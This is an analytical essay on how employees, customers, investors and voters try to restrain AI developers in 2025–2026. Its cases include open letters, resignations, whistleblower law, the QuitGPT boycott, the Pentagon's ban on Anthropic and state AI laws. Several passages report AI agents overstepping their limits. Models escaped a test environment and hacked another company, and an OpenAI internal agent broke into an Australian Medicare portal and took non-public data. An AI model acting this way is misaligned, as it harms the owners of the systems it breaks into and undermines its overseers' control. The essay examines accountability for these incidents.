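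British law can oblige an employer to recognise a union, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree on more. Recognition alone would therefore not oblige Google to bargain over the contract. A union would still give critics a meeting place that Google could not close, and representatives whose job was to keep asking about the contract after the press had lost interest.

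### The letter that the bosses signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest employee campaign of 2026, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It asked nothing of the companies. It appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September.

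Many of the signatories were senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

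The statement was easy to support because its demands were modest. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it called for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on when to slow down or how dangerous AI is. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

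Michels saw party leaders take charge of the young socialists' movement, and he might have been suspicious of a petition that a chief executive had helped to word. A kinder explanation, given in the statement itself, is that leaders and staff may both want to slow down, but each company fears that its rivals would overtake it. In that case employees can achieve only so much by pressing one company, and it makes sense for them to appeal to a government alongside their employers. Even with their bosses' agreement, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. More would probably do so if their bosses disagreed with them.

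Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, soon after models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions in the real world. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, presents the pauses as partly a response to growing concern among employees and others, but the incidents alone were reason enough to stop and investigate. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

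### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

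Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, giving up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His warning is more believable because he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's models were. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

Two Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. So at least some employees can voice serious criticism without leaving. It is harder to find anything that either company did because Coxon resigned, and both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

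Resignations attract attention, but they also remove critics from the company. Hirschman noticed the same effect when Nigeria's most demanding customers left the railways. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and started their own company in 2021. They could then run it as they thought best, but OpenAI lost some of its most cautious senior people and gained a competitor, and five years later Coxon was complaining about the race between the two companies.

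### What employees risk by speaking

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down when journalists reported the practice, and released most former employees from such agreements.

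Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people behind the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter asked AI companies not to use agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. OpenAI's retreat met part of the first request, but only at OpenAI. Companies, including OpenAI, could still use broad confidentiality agreements, which protect legitimate trade secrets but can make employees unsure what they may say.

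American law gives employees who warn of dangers patchy protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. In July 2026, a model broke out of its test environment and reached another company's systems. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned officials that this might happen, because the danger might not have involved breaking any law.

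The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, gives employees of publicly listed companies some extra protection if they report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. It would help someone who discovered that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who thought an honestly described risk was too high.

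California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some employees who warn of danger. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law is aimed at staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered.

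A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former employees of AI companies who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and receive twice the pay they had lost. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

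Congress could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws on how developers build AI models, including California's frontier safety law, for at least three years. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but it has since been split into 11 bills. If Congress passed the override without those protections, employees in California might be worse off.

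Under any such law, employees would still have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a colleague with similar concerns might decide not to risk raising them.

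## What have customers of AI developers achieved by leaving or complaining?

A customer risks much less than an employee by criticising an AI developer. A ChatGPT subscriber who cancels in protest keeps her job and can switch to a rival's chatbot within minutes. But the company also needs her much less than it needs an engineer who knows how to train its next model. Since 2025 customers have protested about the loss of a favourite model, an executive's political donations and a military contract. The US Department of Defense, also a customer, has put pressure on a developer to impose fewer restrictions.

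### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others had talked to it daily for months and felt they had lost a friend. The next day, Sam Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI would bring the model back for paying subscribers. Subscribers had it again within a week, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it.

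This came closer to Bovens' idea of accountability than most consumer protests do, because users questioned the company's leader in public and he answered, although he was not obliged to appear.

As with Coca-Cola's new recipe in 1985, users noticed the change immediately and wanted the old version back for their own use. OpenAI could also restore it fairly cheaply, since it still had the model.

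The reprieve ended after six months, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with only about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be as many as 900,000 people. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts the number of paying subscribers at roughly 50 million, so nearly 2% of them may have been choosing GPT-4o every day.

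OpenAI had other reasons to retire the model. Since the harmful update of April 2025, bereaved families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Some users who demanded its return may have been asking for something that was bad for them, so a company that always gave customers what they wanted would not necessarily be safe.

### A boycott over donations

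Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties organised the QuitGPT campaign, which began in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The donations made up almost a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of 2025. The organisers also objected that the immigration enforcement agency ICE used a tool built on one of OpenAI's models to screen job applicants.

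They wanted to make an example of ChatGPT. According to Mint, their website said this would make chief executives "think twice" about siding with Trump. The site recommended alternatives, including Gemini, Claude and some open-source chatbots.

Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was one of the people who cancelled. He was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers when he heard about Brockman's donation. As he cancelled, OpenAI asked him in a survey what it could have done to keep him, and he told the company not to support the "fascist regime". Surveys like this help with a problem Hirschman identified, that companies have to guess why customers leave. But Stephen had two reasons for leaving, and he might have stayed if ChatGPT had been better at coding.

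By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website. The organisers later claimed that 700,000 users had pledged to cancel, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) says nobody could independently verify that figure.

The campaign grew much faster after 27 February, when the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed and OpenAI made its own agreement within hours. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, and the organisers soon claimed 2.5 million supporters. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared news of the boycott on social media. The total therefore doesn't show how many of them left.

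Even if they had all cancelled, OpenAI could have afforded it. Suppose each of the 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month. The company would have lost

**2.5 million × $20 × 12 = $600 million a year**

In late 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year, so the loss would have been at most 3% of revenue. It was probably far smaller, because most users pay nothing. If 5% of the 2.5 million were subscribers, the share Alberto assumes for users in general, their subscriptions were worth $30 million a year, or about 0.15% of revenue.

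Alberto also borrows a threshold from an experiment by Damon Centola, who found that a committed minority could overturn a small group's convention once it made up 25% of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. As Alberto admits, the experiment was not about products, and 25% seems too high a threshold for a boycott. A company with high costs would be in trouble long before it lost a quarter of its customers, and the organisers could have made executives reconsider without ruining OpenAI.

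### How many users left?

The most widely repeated statistic about the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks mobile apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. That figure measures the change in daily uninstalls, and the share of users who left can't be calculated from it alone. If one user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean that about four in 1,000 removed it that Saturday.

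For at least four days, uninstalls stayed at about three times the previous month's average. In the same example, roughly 12 users in 1,000, instead of the usual 4, would have removed the app over those four days. Some of them may have kept using ChatGPT's website.

The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, which left it only about 2% lower than in the week before. Lee dates the earlier figure to 23 February, a Monday, so it is unclear which days she compared. If she compared the Sunday with that Monday, the app must have had about 19% more users on the Friday than on the Monday, which seems unlikely. She more probably compared the same day in both weeks, in which case most of the weekend's fall happened because people use ChatGPT less at weekends.

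Visits to ChatGPT's American website on the Sunday were 17% lower than on the same comparison date. This could be because the boycott had more effect on the website, or because Lee compared a Sunday with a working day.

Claude's gains were clearer than ChatGPT's losses. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's.

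Switching chatbots was easy. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's saved memories from another chatbot, and ChatGPT users could download their old conversations. A chatbot also remains just as useful even if a user's friends all use another, so people could switch without waiting for others to do the same.

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, thought it could succeed for this reason. He compared it to the Bud Light boycott, which also had a clear target and good alternatives. But Bud Light lost a far larger share of its business than ChatGPT's figures show. One reason may be that most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and care less about American politics. According to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian report on research by the marketing agency Graphite, Americans account for only 8.8% of visits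 to the largest AI assistants, though presumably for more of the revenue.

### A smaller share of a larger market

ChatGPT was losing market share long before anyone organised a boycott. Nolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, before the Pentagon deal.

Estimates for the months after the deal vary greatly. The American Bazaar (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of each assistant's share of users. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) uses website visits counted by Similarweb, another analytics company. Clubic's *Claude n’aurait que 7,8% de chances de rattraper ChatGPT d’ici 2037* (2026) reports website visits counted by two other trackers. Graphite counted visits to apps as well as websites.

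| Reported by | Measure | ChatGPT's earlier share | ChatGPT's later share | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The American Bazaar | Users, January to May 2026 | 50% | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Infobae | Website visits, October 2025 to September 2026 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Clubic | Website visits, August 2025 to August 2026 | 85.6% | 69.1% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* | App and website visits, July to September 2026 | Not given | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |

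Some of these figures are compatible. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds far more visits to ChatGPT's total. About one in five AI users had more than one of these apps by early 2026. The two estimates based only on website visits are harder to reconcile, because one puts Gemini's share at 25% and the other at 12.6%. Both show ChatGPT's share falling by about 15 or 16 percentage points in a year.

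ChatGPT's share fell even as its use grew, because its rivals grew faster. According to Similarweb, visits to ChatGPT's website rose from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September. Graphite's figures show that combined visits to the site and the app reached a record in September. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from about 900 million in February to a reported 1.2 billion. Between October 2025 and September 2026, monthly visits to Gemini's website rose from 1.1 billion to 2.6 billion, and visits to Claude's rose from 157 million to 1 billion.

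The Pentagon dispute probably explains part of Claude's growth. Clubic reports that visits to Claude's website rose by about 151% in March, much more than in a typical month. But ChatGPT's visits also rose that month, by about a billion, then fell by about as much in April. Many of Claude's new users apparently tried it without giving up the chatbot they already used.

Customers also had many reasons to switch that had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Google released Gemini 3 and a popular image generator in late 2025, and it could promote Gemini through its other products. Claude had a good reputation for office work and programming. In February 2026, as OpenAI began showing adverts to free users of ChatGPT, Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials that presented Claude as ad-free. People who left ChatGPT that month might have wanted to avoid adverts, protest against Trump or get better code.

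The boycott continued after March. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) found the campaign still gaining attention in June, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called for a wider boycott.

Customers give up more when a boycott covers more AI developers, because they have fewer good alternatives. Each developer can also gain less by behaving better than the others. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March, by contrast, gave up very little and rewarded a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

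### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract. In early March Altman admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal, and said it would add wording to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In July OpenAI published principles for its national security work, in which it said that its defence contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

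Altman had already claimed in February that the agreement contained technical safeguards, so the protests may have led to clearer wording rather than new limits. Employees and journalists were criticising the deal at the same time, so it is also hard to say whose protests mattered. OpenAI responded within days, before it could have known what the boycott would cost, which fits King's finding that companies worry more about their reputations than about lost sales. None of the changes dealt with QuitGPT's original complaint, since Brockman could still give his own money to whomever he liked.

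### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The Pentagon had a $200 million contract with Anthropic when the company refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Most customers who dislike a supplier's terms can only complain or go elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in his department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in work for the department.

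The contract was not very important to Anthropic. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 4% of revenue. The ban on contractors was potentially more damaging because it restricted what Anthropic could sell to other companies, which few private customers could do to a supplier.

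Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled in its favour. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The court held that a company openly enforcing limits in its contract did not fit that description.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The dissenting judge,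 Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to the same label. Anthropic also asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels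 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it found other suppliers. OpenAI made its agreement the same day, and Google later accepted "any lawful purpose". Both companies had seen what could happen to a developer that refused. Unlike ordinary customers, the Pentagon knew exactly what Anthropic had refused, didn't have to persuade millions of other people to act, and could impose the penalty itself. In terms of the deterrence condition, a buyer like this can make a sanction almost certain. The Pentagon used that power to make developers loosen their restrictions, whereas the people who marched outside OpenAI wanted tighter ones.

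Even so, a developer with a product few others can match has some power to refuse. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, even though most of that period came after the ban. The rest of the federal government could still buy its products. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering a cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Organisations in an earlier trial said they found at least 129,000 confirmed software vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic did not publish how serious these were or how many had been fixed. The former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos.

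### Business customers

A private company can't call a supplier a national security risk, but the largest corporate customers matter far more to an AI developer than individual subscribers do. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. That revenue was about $33 billion, using thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, so the five customers paid an average of roughly $1.65 billion each. It would take about nine million people on a $20 monthly plan to match one such customer over nine months.

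Five customers can also coordinate much more easily than millions. If two or three of them said they would leave unless Anthropic restored its promise to pause, Anthropic's leaders would have to take them seriously. But large companies seldom have a reason to make this threat. They buy AI to write software or answer their own customers' questions, and a pause might deprive them of a better model.

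Large customers would also have trouble leaving. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a survey of 500 American executives in which 47% said their company would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier, which produced the survey, sells automation software and might benefit from such worries, but the problem is real. In the summer of 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. According to a software executive quoted by ITPro, Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everybody, and customers who had not planned for this had to respond in a hurry.

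Business customers have few suppliers to choose from. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. A business that objected to military work could find fault with all three, since even Anthropic had worked for the Pentagon and refused only two uses.

Suppliers can make leaving harder by tying products together. In November 2026, more than 540 Google employees signed a union petition asking the company to stop cutting off Search for schools that turn off its AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*).

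Rapid growth also hides departures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 a group of customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the group was now spending about $900, even though some had left. Suppose 100 businesses spent $1 million each last year. If ten left in protest and the other 90 each spent $9 million this year, revenue would rise from $100 million to $810 million. In Hirschman's account, managers look for a fault when revenue falls, so these departures would not prompt them to look for one.

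### Investors' money

Until recently Anthropic depended more on investors than on customers. In 2025 it made an operating loss of $8.06 billion, and customers paid only 36% of its running costs of about $12.65 billion. A company can survive a boycott in that position for as long as investors keep funding it. Anthropic now depends much more on customers' payments, which covered about 96% of its costs in the first half of 2026, when its operating loss was $693 million.

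Investors still affect how much a developer listens to its customers, because they pay for growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic's deals for chips, data centres and computing power could cost it as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a *New York Times* count that The Indian Express reports. That would average about $80 billion a year, far more than its customers paid in the first nine months of 2026. It can afford this only if sales keep growing or investors cover the difference.

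A boycott might do more damage by worrying investors than by reducing revenue. When Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45%, its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, according to thezvi. At the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion then being discussed, that is a drop of $60 billion to $80 billion. This is at least 100 times the most revenue that OpenAI could have lost in a year from QuitGPT's 2.5 million supporters. But investors react this way to any sign of slower growth, including a decision to turn down a profitable customer or delay a dangerous model.

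Some of Anthropic's suppliers have more power over it than most of its customers do. Amazon and Google have invested in the company, rent it computing power and handle about 48% of its sales through their cloud services. Google also competes with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceX's AI business, which makes a rival chatbot. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so he could put pressure on Anthropic without organising a boycott.

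## Can voters restrain AI developers through government?

Citizens of a democracy cannot choose any director of Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can elect the people who make the laws these companies have to obey. This restrains an AI developer only if voters want it restrained and care enough to vote accordingly, the legislators they elect pass a law, and the law changes what the company does. State attorneys general have used existing charity law to win concessions from OpenAI, but most of the restraints people have in mind would need new laws.

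### What people want

In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

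Gallup's question is better than most because it includes a downside. But "more slowly" is vague, and people might answer differently if they thought it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment. The question also combined safety with data security, so people who cared only about their personal data would have given the same answer as people who feared a catastrophe.

Americans do not seem to have become more relaxed since then. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that in the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In an August 2026 JWS Research survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% as an opportunity and 28% were torn, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

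### Do they vote on it?

Evidence on how much AI affects people's votes is mixed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter published just before the election, says polls did not yet show AI ranking high among the issues that decide votes. But *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

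Both could be true, because a voter can call prices, health care, immigration and AI all major factors but can put only one first. The exit poll question also covered data centres, which many people oppose because they fear higher electricity bills.

Voters were much more decisive when they could vote on data centres separately. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. A ballot measure lets voters decide one issue without having to accept or reject a party's whole programme. But these votes concerned buildings near people's homes. They might slow a developer slightly by making computing power scarcer, but they don't affect how it tests a model or whether it reports an accident.

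### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Stan describes Leading the Future as wanting light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a linked nonprofit on condition that the money is not spent on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigning.

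NDTV Profit gives each network's spending and results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. If a group backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight who each had an even chance, 44 of the 48 would win on average even if its money made no difference. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

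The industry did badly in close races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Counting cryptocurrency and AI money together, White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side it supported had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided.

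These results can't be read as a verdict on AI, because Democrats did very well across the country and most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network had backed them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes some winners who had campaigned against technology companies, but many of them might have won without mentioning AI.

The networks' biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendlier congressman. Money is unlikely to explain the result, since Bores's supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents.

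Defeating Bores may still have been useful as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said the aim was to "intimidate" them into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. This reverses the deterrence condition, because a company's allies are threatening the people who are supposed to restrain it. A legislator who fears an $8 million campaign against her may decide not to propose a bill, and a count of the industry's successes would miss that.

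The threat seems to have become less credible since June. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some of the politicians the network helped don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First, meanwhile, helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado.

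### Why the states acted first

A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one that the other 59 support. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed this out after the election as a warning to people who want regulation.

The same rule also hinders Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state laws. That would usually take 60 Senate votes too. If Congress does nothing, states can keep passing laws, and their policies tend to follow public opinion, although slowly.

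The new Democratic majority in the House can hold hearings and demand documents even if it passes no laws. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that technology executives will face many subpoenas (Miller and colleagues). Hearings could give the public the kind of forum that Bovens thinks accountability requires, although they could not impose fines.

### What the laws demand

California's law on safety frameworks carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic endorsed California's law. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of it and asked Congress for a national standard.

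Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 deals with independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors. Audits could make the public less dependent on what developers report about themselves, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from companies, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused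 to sign.

The size of a fine matters for companies this large. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. Suppose a developer could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety work the law requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the authorities were certain to find out. A $1 billion fine would deter it if it thought it had more than a 10% chance of having to pay.

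A developer that breaks a safety law may lose customers or face lawsuits as well as fines. But its leaders may not suffer personally from any of these.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee but has no penalties. The companies' agreement is not surprising, because the accord is voluntary and they can leave at any time. Google's promise not to build weapons and Anthropic's promise to pause were also voluntary, and both companies dropped them.

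### Australia questions OpenAI

In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee publicly questioned OpenAI about a breach by one of its internal agents. In June the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

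Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the message the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach in late September, about three months after it happened.

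On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in Sydney. Its 12 members came from the governing party, the opposition and outside both. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Altman had declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to make someone in San Francisco attend.

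The hearing met much of Bovens' definition of accountability, unlike the ChatGPT users' complaints of April 2025. However, the committee could question OpenAI about the breach only because the company had reported it itself.

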